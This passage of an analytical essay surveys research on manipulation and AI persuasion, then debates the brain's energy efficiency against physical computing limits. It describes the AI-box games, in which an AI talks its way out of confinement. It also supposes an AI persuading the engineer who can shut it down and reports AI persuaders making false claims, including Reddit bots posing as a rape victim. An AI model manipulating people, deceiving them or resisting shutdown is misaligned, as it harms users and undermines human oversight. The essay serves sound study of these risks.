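The most complete control works through chemistry. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* grows inside carpenter ants. Shortly before death, an infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant and clamps its jaws on the underside of a leaf. A stalk then grows out of the ant's head and drops spores on the ground. Sandra Andersen and colleagues found in 2009 that most of the dead ants in a Thai forest were about 25 centimetres above the soil, where the temperature and humidity suit the fungus.

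The fungus's control is also specialised. When Charissa de Bekker and colleagues infected several species of ant in 2014, the fungus killed them all but changed the behaviour only of the species it infects in the wild. A 48-million-year-old fossil leaf from Germany has what look like the same bite marks, so the fungus has had a long time to adapt to its hosts.

The parasite *Toxoplasma*, which can reproduce sexually only in cats, has a weaker effect on a wider range of animals. In 2000 Manuel Berdoy and colleagues found that infected rats lost their aversion to the smell of cats, and some seemed to prefer it. Later experiments on rodents gave mixed results. In 2016 Karen Sugden and colleagues studied 837 New Zealanders, more than a quarter of whom had antibodies to the parasite, and found little sign that it had affected their personality, self-control or mental health.

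Both parasites work from inside the host's body. An AI on a screen can't release chemicals into anyone's brain, so the ants are no evidence about what it could do by talking.

A cuckoo chick manipulates its hosts through their senses, which is closer to what an AI could do. Alone in a reed warbler's nest, it gets about as much food as a whole brood of young warblers because its rapid calls sound like a nest full of hungry birds. Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble showed this in 1998 by putting a single blackbird chick, about the size of a young cuckoo, into reed warblers' nests. The parents brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo, but when the researchers also played recordings of a cuckoo chick's calls, the parents brought it as much.

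Designed objects can trigger a behavior more strongly than natural signals do. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to ask for food. Around 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that a thin red rod with three white bands drew about a quarter more pecks from chicks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also reported that an oystercatcher would try to sit on an enormous artificial egg instead of its own. Biologists call such objects *supernormal stimuli*.

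Tinbergen's rod is the best animal evidence for the superiority claim, because gull chicks responded more strongly to this artificial signal than to the real one. Gulls didn't evolve around red rods, so the chicks had no evolved resistance to them. People didn't evolve with sweets or slot machines either, and may be vulnerable to them in a similar way. But the rod only somewhat increased a behavior the chicks already had. Nobody has found a picture or phrase that makes people adopt a new plan as reliably as a red rod makes a gull chick peck.

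### Cult leaders, swindlers and the ones nobody remembers

Only people manipulate each other through arguments and stories. In November 1978, more than 900 members of Jim Jones's Peoples Temple died in Guyana, about a third of them children. Most died by cyanide poisoning on his orders. The deaths show how far a persuader can lead people, but Jones didn't rely on words alone. He had known many of his followers for years and had moved them to a remote jungle settlement, where armed guards stood by as they died.

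Ordinary recruiters are much less successful. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended Unification Church ("Moonie") workshops near London in 1979. Roughly nine in ten never joined, and most of those who did left within a few years. Scammers also fail most of the time. In a test reported in 2023, Lei Yu and colleagues posed as a government agency and contacted 644 older Americans about a supposed problem with their accounts. About a sixth engaged without expressing doubt.

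Another example comes from AI research. In 2002 Yudkowsky began playing the part of an AI locked in a computer, trying to persuade volunteers over text chat to let it out. The volunteers had been sure they would refuse. By his own account he won three of five games, but he has not published the conversations.

We remember Jones, and Victor Lustig, who supposedly sold the Eiffel Tower for scrap, because they succeeded. Nobody writes books about preachers without followers. Luck alone would produce some impressive records. Suppose a million people each try to win over five strangers, with a one in ten chance each time. About ten of them will win over all five, even if none has any special talent. To measure talent, someone has to choose the persuaders before seeing how they do and then count the failures too. (A similar problem affects what we can infer from our own existence about how easily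 intelligence evolves.)

### The argument for going beyond the best humans

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch 2026, Forethought) argues that AI could significantly exceed the best human persuaders and is reasonably likely to do so soon. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include lying, building relationships and changing what people expect others to do, for example by convincing each general that the others will support a coup. Linch counts an AI as superhuman if it is substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, even if it has no magic words that hijack the mind.

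The most persuasive people are probably not the limit of persuasion. Even a great politician can hold only one conversation at a time, gets tired, and rarely learns which sentence changed someone's mind. An AI developer can record how much each of thousands of conversations shifted a person's opinion and train a model on the results.

The main reason for doubt is that the targets of manipulation evolved too. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are good at judging whom to trust, because anyone who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. Political campaigns do find people hard to persuade. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on how Americans vote in general elections. A persuader several times better than a human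 campaigner might therefore still achieve very little.

### Champion debaters against chatbots

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the best test so far between October 2025 and May 2026, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They paired 6,923 people with human or AI persuaders without telling them which they had. In three of the four experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

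The team also avoided counting only successful persuaders. They recruited some persuaders at random and found others through a tournament, where they measured the results of all 1,154 entrants.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best tournament entrants | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
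| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AIs shifted opinions by about 13 points. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. The most persuasive of the 275 people in these first two experiments was a coached debater, with an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

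Some people are more persuasive than others, but the differences were modest. Tournament winners did 2.5 points better than people picked at random, and some of that gap may be due to higher pay and more practice. But these were conversations between strangers, and Jones's talents might not have shown up in 14 minutes of typing.

The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting each person give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, which is a much larger effect, though people were giving up very little money.

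Changing people's opinions also doesn't guarantee that they will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI models asked people to sign one of eight real UK petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues say that work showed that effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act.

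*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that chatbots were more persuasive than humans, with an average effect of 0.203 scale points against 0.135. But the humans appeared in 30-to-60-second videos, so the result partly reflects the advantage of a conversation over an advertisement.

Altman's prediction has therefore come true for short text conversations about policy, but not for persuasion in Linch's broader sense. Linch (2026) guessed in an earlier article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, that AI's overall ability lay between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Linch is also now somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research.

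### Why the AIs won

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AIs wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AIs write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the AIs' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Persuasive effect seems to depend on the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The experiments don't show why. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader cares about.

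This explanation suggests that human reading speed sets a limit. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a 294-word reply already takes them more than a minute, and a model that wrote a thousand times faster could not get any more across. Further gains would have to come from better choices of what to say, and there the AIs only tied with well-prepared human experts. That is still impressive, but it is much weaker evidence of superhuman insight into people than the headline result suggests.

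AI models that make more claims can also be less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that AI models had made while trying to persuade people, and rated 81 per cent of them accurate (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. This instruction also made models more persuasive.

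The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied.

### Bigger models, training and personal data

The 2025 experiments are also the best evidence on whether persuasion improves with model size. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. On average, models trained with ten times as much computation shifted opinions by another 1.6 points. At that rate, adding ten points would take about two million times as much computation.

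Training methods mattered more at the top of the range. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong link between general capability and success at persuasion, so more capable models will probably be more persuasive even if size alone does little.

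Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to select for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 candidate replies and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. It added less than a point, on average, to the effect of commercial models.

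The team estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In the 2026 experiments, newer models shifted opinions by about 13 points. The issues and participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but there is no sign yet of a sudden jump in persuasiveness.

Many people have worried that AI would use personal data to persuade. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. With that information, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81 per cent, compared with a human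 who lacked it. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time (1.81/2.81). Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than the humans.

The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. An *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that result after a recalculation raised the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes research on personalisation as conflicting. In the much larger 2025 experiments, personal data never added more than one point. A list of facts about someone may be a poor substitute for knowing them as a friend or a cult leader does.

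### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the conversations about charity, participants received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

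The 2025 experiments covered a shorter period and found slower fading, with 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remaining after one month. The effect looked more durable still in an earlier and more famous study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later.

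*Science* has since attached an expression of concern to that paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the authors had inconsistently applied their rules for screening participants. The authors say a reanalysis supports their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The experiment also had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a patient person with the same facts would have done as well.

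### Targets that learn

Even birds learn to resist manipulation. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about 40 per cent of the chicks of one cuckoo species that lays eggs in their nests. In 2009 Nick Davies and Justin Welbergen showed that reed warblers attack cuckoos more readily after watching their neighbours do so.

People can adapt within minutes. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025; often cited as Schoenegger et al.), 888 people took a ten-question quiz that rewarded correct answers. Most chatted with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz-taker.

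| | Claude | Paid humans | No partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the partner's advice, overall | 67.5% | 59.9% | – |
| Followed advice towards a wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost about a point with every question, while the humans' performance did not decline. At that rate, Claude's lead would have disappeared after about 14 questions. The drop was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. A second model, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar decline and was no more persuasive than the humans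 overall.

These quiz takers could learn because the questions had right answers, which they sometimes knew. Politics rarely gives such clear feedback, and people do not automatically distrust an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants argued with a language model, but some believed it was another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade it because they thought its opinion was fixed.

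The experiments also prevent people from asking somebody else, which is an important defence. Liu and colleagues banned web searches and AI tools, and each quiz taker faced the persuader alone. Outside a laboratory, if a chatbot urges someone to empty a bank account, they can phone a relative. Jones made that very difficult for his followers by taking them to Guyana. An AI would find it harder to isolate people, but it might not have to if most of them asked the same AI for a second opinion.

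### Millions of conversations at once

An AI could talk individually to millions of people, which no natural persuader could do. This difference favours the AI more than any other, and it can make even a tiny success rate worthwhile. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues tracked nearly 350 million spam emails advertising medicines and counted 28 attempted purchases. If one person in 100,000 would do something drastic because a chatbot asked, an AI that talked to 100 million people would find a thousand such people.

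Scale helps much less when the AI needs to persuade a particular person, such as the engineer who can shut it down. It could practice on similar people, but it might get only one attempt at the real target. An AI that talks to millions of people also has millions of potential witnesses. A swindler caught in one town can move to another, but a warning about a widely used AI model applies to every copy of it.

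A persuader also has to get people to listen. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that laboratory results don't carry over to real life, because volunteers have already agreed to pay attention. When one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 per cent replied. Of those, 10 to 20 per cent kept the conversation going for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 contacted.

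Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than the response rate, which measures the obstacle directly. An advertisement made with AI is not a conversation, and polls can be wrong for many other reasons.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers getting people's attention the hard part of persuasion. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Reaching voters is still expensive, even though AI can write the messages for almost nothing.

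One experiment did influence people who hadn't signed up for a study. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users. One account falsely claimed to be a rape victim, and another a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a public outcry. The forum's users had asked for arguments, so they were easier to reach than most voters.

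The attention problem mostly disappears for an AI that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start those conversations themselves. A model, or a company that controlled one, could try to influence them without sending unwanted texts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of a short exchange mostly fades within months, but they leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen it. A chatbot that someone talks to every day for years would have the kind of long relationship that Jones had with many of his followers, and no experiment has yet measured how persuasive such a chatbot could be.

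## The brain's energy use and the limits of computing

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it is an existence proof that human-level thinking can run on very little power. The chatbots that beat human debaters in Hackenburg's experiments ran on chips that each draw hundreds of watts or more.

Yudkowsky thinks machines could do the same work on far less than those 20 watts. Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in graphics chips and machine learning, thinks the brain is already close to the best energy efficiency that any practical computer could reach. If he is right, the brain is more like ATP synthase, whose efficiency engineers could hardly improve on, than like a bird, which an aeroplane can outrun.

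### How much computing a brain does

To compare a brain with a chip, we need to know how much computing it would take to do what the brain does. Carlsmith (2020) used four methods to estimate this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He measured computing in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does per second.

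His "mechanistic" method counts events in the brain. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. If each synapse passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The low end covers little more than a multiplication per signal, while the high end leaves room for learning and for more complicated processing inside the neuron.

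The "functional" method starts with a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, which sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that each fibre signals ten times a second whether its patch of the view contains an edge or a movement, and that a robot needs about 100 calculations for each signal. That makes 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger, depending on whether you compare neurons, weight or synapses, so this method gives an estimate of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain.

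Recent neural networks that predict the exact signals of retinal cells need far more computation, and scaling them up to the size of the brain gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a high figure, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

Of the other two methods, one uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on the computing power needed, and the other uses the signal traffic between the brain's parts as a rough guide to its capacity. Carlsmith didn't vet the estimates based on traffic. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These figures assume the right software and enough memory, and they don't imply that neurons do arithmetic.

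Estimates are much higher if the computer has to copy the brain's biology and not just its abilities. In 2023 Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan concluded from the energy use of detailed brain simulations that simulating a whole brain this way would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces. Matching the brain's abilities may take far less, just as adding two numbers takes far less computing than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

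### Brains and chips, watt for watt

Christiano's comparison used the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. He credited it with 50 trillion FLOP/s at 300 watts, and the brain with perhaps 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) at 20 watts. On those figures, the brain does 300 times as much computation per watt.

He thought this exaggerated the brain's lead by about a factor of ten. The chip moves more data per operation than a brain-like program would need, and it calculates with 16-bit numbers when 8 bits would probably be enough. The comparison also used the top of his range for the brain, which ran from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. His best guess was that silicon was about 30 times less efficient than the brain.

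Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which began shipping in 2025, draws up to 1,400 watts and has a peak speed of about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Christiano put the V100's speed at 40 per cent of its peak. The same percentage gives the new chip 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is his figure for a brain. The chip uses 70 times as much power as the brain, so the raw gap in energy efficiency has shrunk from a factor of 300 to 70 in eight years. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, which reduces the gap to 35.

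These ratios depend heavily on which of Carlsmith's figures is right:

| Computing needed to match a brain (FLOP/s) | Power using V100s | Power using Blackwell Ultras | Blackwell Ultra compared with a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 60 watts | 14 watts | Uses less |
| 10¹⁴ | 600 watts | 140 watts | 7 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 kilowatts | 1.4 kilowatts | 70 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 600 kilowatts | 140 kilowatts | 7,000 times |

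At the bottom of the range, silicon has already overtaken the brain. At the top, it is nearly four orders of magnitude behind.

Chips also fall short on memory. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell estimates that a synapse stores roughly 5 bits. At that rate, 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses store 125 terabytes, while a Blackwell Ultra holds 0.288 terabytes. Storing a single brain-sized network would take over 400 of these chips. Together they would be fast enough to run several hundred copies at once, which would make the power per copy reasonable, but running even one copy would require all of the chips.

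### What 20 watts could pay for

We need a physical limit to work out how much better a computer could get, because comparing the brain with chips can't establish that. The usual limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing information releases heat.

Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, with equal chances, and a computer resets it to 0. Before the reset the cell could have been in two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Its entropy, which measures the number of possible states, has fallen by k_B ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much, and at temperature *T* this means absorbing heat of at least

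*E* = k_B*T* ln 2.

At body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts would therefore power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

That is about 34 million erasures per second for each of the brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. But a synapse passes on a signal about once a second or less. An ordinary digital circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has a few hundred logic gates, most of which lose about one bit each time they operate. Even if each signal did as much computation as a hundred such multiplications, the synapse would need tens of thousands of erasures per second, not 34 million. So the brain is very unlikely to use most of its energy on erasures it can't avoid.

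Carlsmith asked several physicists about this calculation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan accepts the result as a loose upper bound but thinks the true figure is many orders of magnitude lower. He compares it to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. Neurons waste energy by making their signals large enough to stand out from the noise and by relying on molecules diffusing from place to place.

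Jess Riedel agrees. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), he pointed out that most of what goes on in a brain, such as keeping cells alive, produces entropy without computing anything, and that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert called the bound a legitimate first pass that probably leads to a large overestimate. He had calculated that ribosomes come within a factor of about 100 of Landauer's limit when they make proteins, and he expected neurons to do much worse. That fits the earlier pattern that evolution's most efficient designs are small, very old and in constant use.

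Some measurements support the physicists. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated from experiments on blowfly eyes that sending one bit across a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules of ATP. Each molecule releases enough energy to erase nearly 30 bits at the Landauer minimum, so the synapse uses about 300,000 times that minimum. Sending a bit along a nerve as spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons use over longer distances) takes at least a hundred times more energy than sending it across a synapse.

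### Cannell's three arguments

Yudkowsky had reached a similar number. In a 2021 essay that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he estimated that the brain spends about half a million times as much energy on computing as thermodynamics requires. He attributed this to neurons having to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of their fibres before they can fire again. He contrasted neurons with the enzyme ATP synthase, which is at least a billion years older than brains.

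Cannell replied that Landauer's figure is the wrong standard, because no useful computer could reach it. In *Brain Efficiency* he raises the minimum in three steps.

In a conventional computer, an energy barrier keeps each bit from flipping by accident. Heat can still flip the bit, with a probability of roughly e^(−*E*/k_B*T*) for a barrier of height *E*. At room temperature, a barrier equal to the Landauer energy, about 0.018 electronvolts, gives an error probability of one half, no better than a coin toss. A barrier of 1 electronvolt lowers that probability to about two in 10¹⁷ but requires over 50 times as much energy.

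Synapses use analog signals rather than clean 0s and 1s. Cannell compares a synapse to a device that multiplies the incoming signal by a stored strength and represents the result by how many ions flow. When many particles each behave partly at random, the noise in their total grows as the square root of their number, so the number of levels a receiver can tell apart also grows as the square root. Eight-bit precision means 256 levels, which takes about 256², or 65,536, particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000, and at the low voltages neurons use, each multiplication then takes around 6,000 electronvolts.

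He estimates that the brain's wiring contains about a billion metres of nerve fibre, and treats each nanometre as a separate device that uses up to 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit. At 10 bits a second, the wiring needs about 1 watt.

By the same reasoning, he estimates that the synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt, and he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for something its size.

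If the brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and each passes on a signal every two seconds, its 20 watts allow 1.25 million electronvolts per signal.

| Least energy that a signal is supposed to need | Electronvolts | What the brain uses, compared with that |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 0.018 | About 70 million times as much |
| Erasing the two numbers in an 8-bit multiplication | 0.3 | 4 million times |
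| Cannell's analog multiplication | 6,000 | 200 times |
| Cannell's wiring, at 1 watt for the whole brain | 60,000 | 20 times |

Nobody disputes the top line of this table as physics. The argument is about which line describes the brain's job.

Yudkowsky told Cannell that his result failed a basic sanity check. Each signal releases some 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, which the cell then has to collect again, and he couldn't see how such a process could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that the large number of molecules is necessary, since an analog signal needs many particles to be precise.

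That is a good explanation of what the ions might be for, but it works only if synapses need 8-bit precision. In the measurements Cannell cites, synapses in one part of the brain average around 5 bits of precision, which by the same square-root rule takes about 1,000 particles instead of 65,536. He replies that the most precise synapses use most of the energy. But many synapses release no neurotransmitter for a large share of the spikes that reach them, which is hard to reconcile with each signal carrying out a precise multiplication.

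### The rebuttal

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a writer who uses the name DaemonicSigil, answered all three arguments.

A computer needs a high energy barrier to store a bit reliably, but it doesn't have to turn all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit. In principle, it can recover everything except the Landauer minimum. Cannell cited the computer scientist Michael Frank for the higher energy figure, but Frank assumed only temporarily that all the energy is lost, and said later in the same paper that some of it can be saved.

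On analog signals, no law of physics requires a computer to multiply by counting ions. A digital device could do the same multiplication and lose only the 16 bits of the two original numbers, at a cost of about 0.3 electronvolts. (This assumes that the device also avoids losing information in the steps between, which ordinary circuits don't.)

Moving a bit along a wire isn't the same as erasing it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconductors can carry signals with almost no loss, and a future inventor might find another way. DaemonicSigil concluded that the brain might still be the most efficient computer anyone could build, but if so, the reason would be engineering difficulty rather than thermodynamics.

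In the discussion below the rebuttal, Cannell said that he had meant only "conventional non-exotic irreversible computers", the kind that people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he more or less agrees with Yudkowsky's claim if it means that a fully reversible computer, one that never erases anything, could beat the brain's energy efficiency by six orders of magnitude. He thinks the claim is false if it means that a computer could do so without becoming much bigger, slower or more fragile. An improvement that large would leave less than 1 electronvolt for each synaptic signal, too little for one reliable bit in a conventional machine.

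The narrower claim ran into trouble as well. Cannell helped to fund a small prize for the best technical arguments about his work, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports the results. One winner, who writes as spxtr, considered 100 metres of an ordinary coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in, 0.906 watts turn into heat along the way, and the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore

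0.906 / (1.6 × 10¹¹ × 100,000 mm) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre.

Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10⁻¹⁴, nearly 200 times higher. The cable is ordinary, and it shows that his bound isn't a law of physics. But it is nearly 3 centimetres thick, so it doesn't show that a wire thin enough for a chip could beat that bound.

The physicist Steven Byrnes, another winner, explained what was wrong with the bound. Cannell modeled a wire as a row of tiny cells that copy a bit from one to the next, using energy for each copy. On a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole length at almost the same time, so there is no chain of copies to use that energy.

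Charging a thin wire takes *CV*² of energy, where *C* is its capacitance and *V* the voltage. A millimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads, so charging it to 0.7 volts takes about 10⁻¹³ joules. At the brain's 0.07 volts, it would take a hundredth of that, which is a tenth of Cannell's minimum. Thermal noise would disturb the voltage by only about 0.14 millivolts, so the signal would still be clear. The difficulty is in the transistors at the ends of the wire. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current by a factor of ten, so 70 millivolts can barely turn one off.

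The contest's organiser had given a talk in support of Cannell's view but ended up much more sceptical of it. That seems right about the physics, but Cannell's case is better as a description of how hard the engineering is. He points out that if six orders of magnitude of improvement were easily available, chipmakers should not be running into difficulties while their chips still trail the brain. The brain also uses about a fifth of a resting person's food energy, which mattered a great deal to our ancestors. Wolpert thought this was a good reason to presume strong selection for efficiency in the brain. But selection could act only on the slow, wet and leaky cells that already existed.

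### Reversible and brain-like chips

Some engineers are trying to build the kind of computer that Cannell left out. When an ordinary chip charges a wire, it connects the wire abruptly to the power supply, and half of the *CV*² turns into heat at once. The other half follows when the chip connects the wire to the ground. If the voltage rises gradually over a time *t* instead, the loss in a wire of resistance *R* is only about

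(*RC*/*t*) × *CV*²,

and the circuit can return most of the energy to the supply afterwards. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth. A reversible chip would therefore save energy by running slowly, and its owner would need more of them to get the same work done.

Wolpert told Carlsmith that such machines can't avoid Landauer's limit, because they have to store a record of every step and eventually erase it. Riedel disagreed, and he has the better argument. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can finish a calculation, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backwards. This clears the record without erasing anything, so the computer eventually has to erase only the inputs and answers. Riedel estimated that the extra work slows the calculation by a factor of two or three. He also observed that there is little point in avoiding erasures while chips waste thousands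 of times the Landauer energy in other ways.

In 2023 Cannell described reversible computing as, roughly, the field of Michael Frank and some graduate students. Frank has since joined Vaire Computing, a British start-up. In 2025 the company announced a test chip that recovered part of the energy its circuits used, and it hopes eventually to cut energy use by a factor of up to 4,000. The chip is a real step towards showing that reversible computers can be built, but it is a long way from a processor that can run an AI model.

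Other projects copy the brain more directly, mostly by keeping memory and computing in the same place. In August 2025 Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, a computer with more than 2 billion artificial neurons and 100 billion synapses that runs on about 2,000 watts. That is 20 billionths of a watt per synapse, about 200,000 times what the brain uses. The comparison is crude, since electronic synapses can work much faster than real ones, but imitating the brain's layout in silicon doesn't reproduce its efficiency.

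Changing the components may help more. In 2025 Jun Yao and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst made an artificial neuron from protein nanowires grown by bacteria. It works at about 0.1 volts, close to the voltage of a real neuron, and Yao said earlier versions used ten times the voltage and a hundred times the power. The same year, the American company Extropic proposed chips that use the random jitter of transistors to generate images. It estimated that they could match a graphics chip on a simple image test using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate comes from a model of a larger machine that the company hadn't built, and the test used small pictures of clothes, so it is weak evidence of how much energy the chips would save in running a large AI model.

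### What the power bill means for AI risk

If Cannell is right, no practical computer will ever do a brain's work on much less than 20 watts. A power station that produces a billion watts could still run 50 million 20-watt machines. It could run about 500,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, which use roughly 1.9 kilowatts each, including the rest of the rack, and are each as fast as a brain by Carlsmith's central figure. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each chip would cost less than 10 cents an hour. Even for a machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, electricity would cost $10 an hour, which is less than many people earn.

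Readers made this point in comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. One wrote that a superintelligence could "make a brain the size of a factory", and asked why efficiency mattered. Cannell largely accepts this and expects machines to beat brains through scale, speed and power, much as aircraft beat birds without being as energy-efficient as an albatross.

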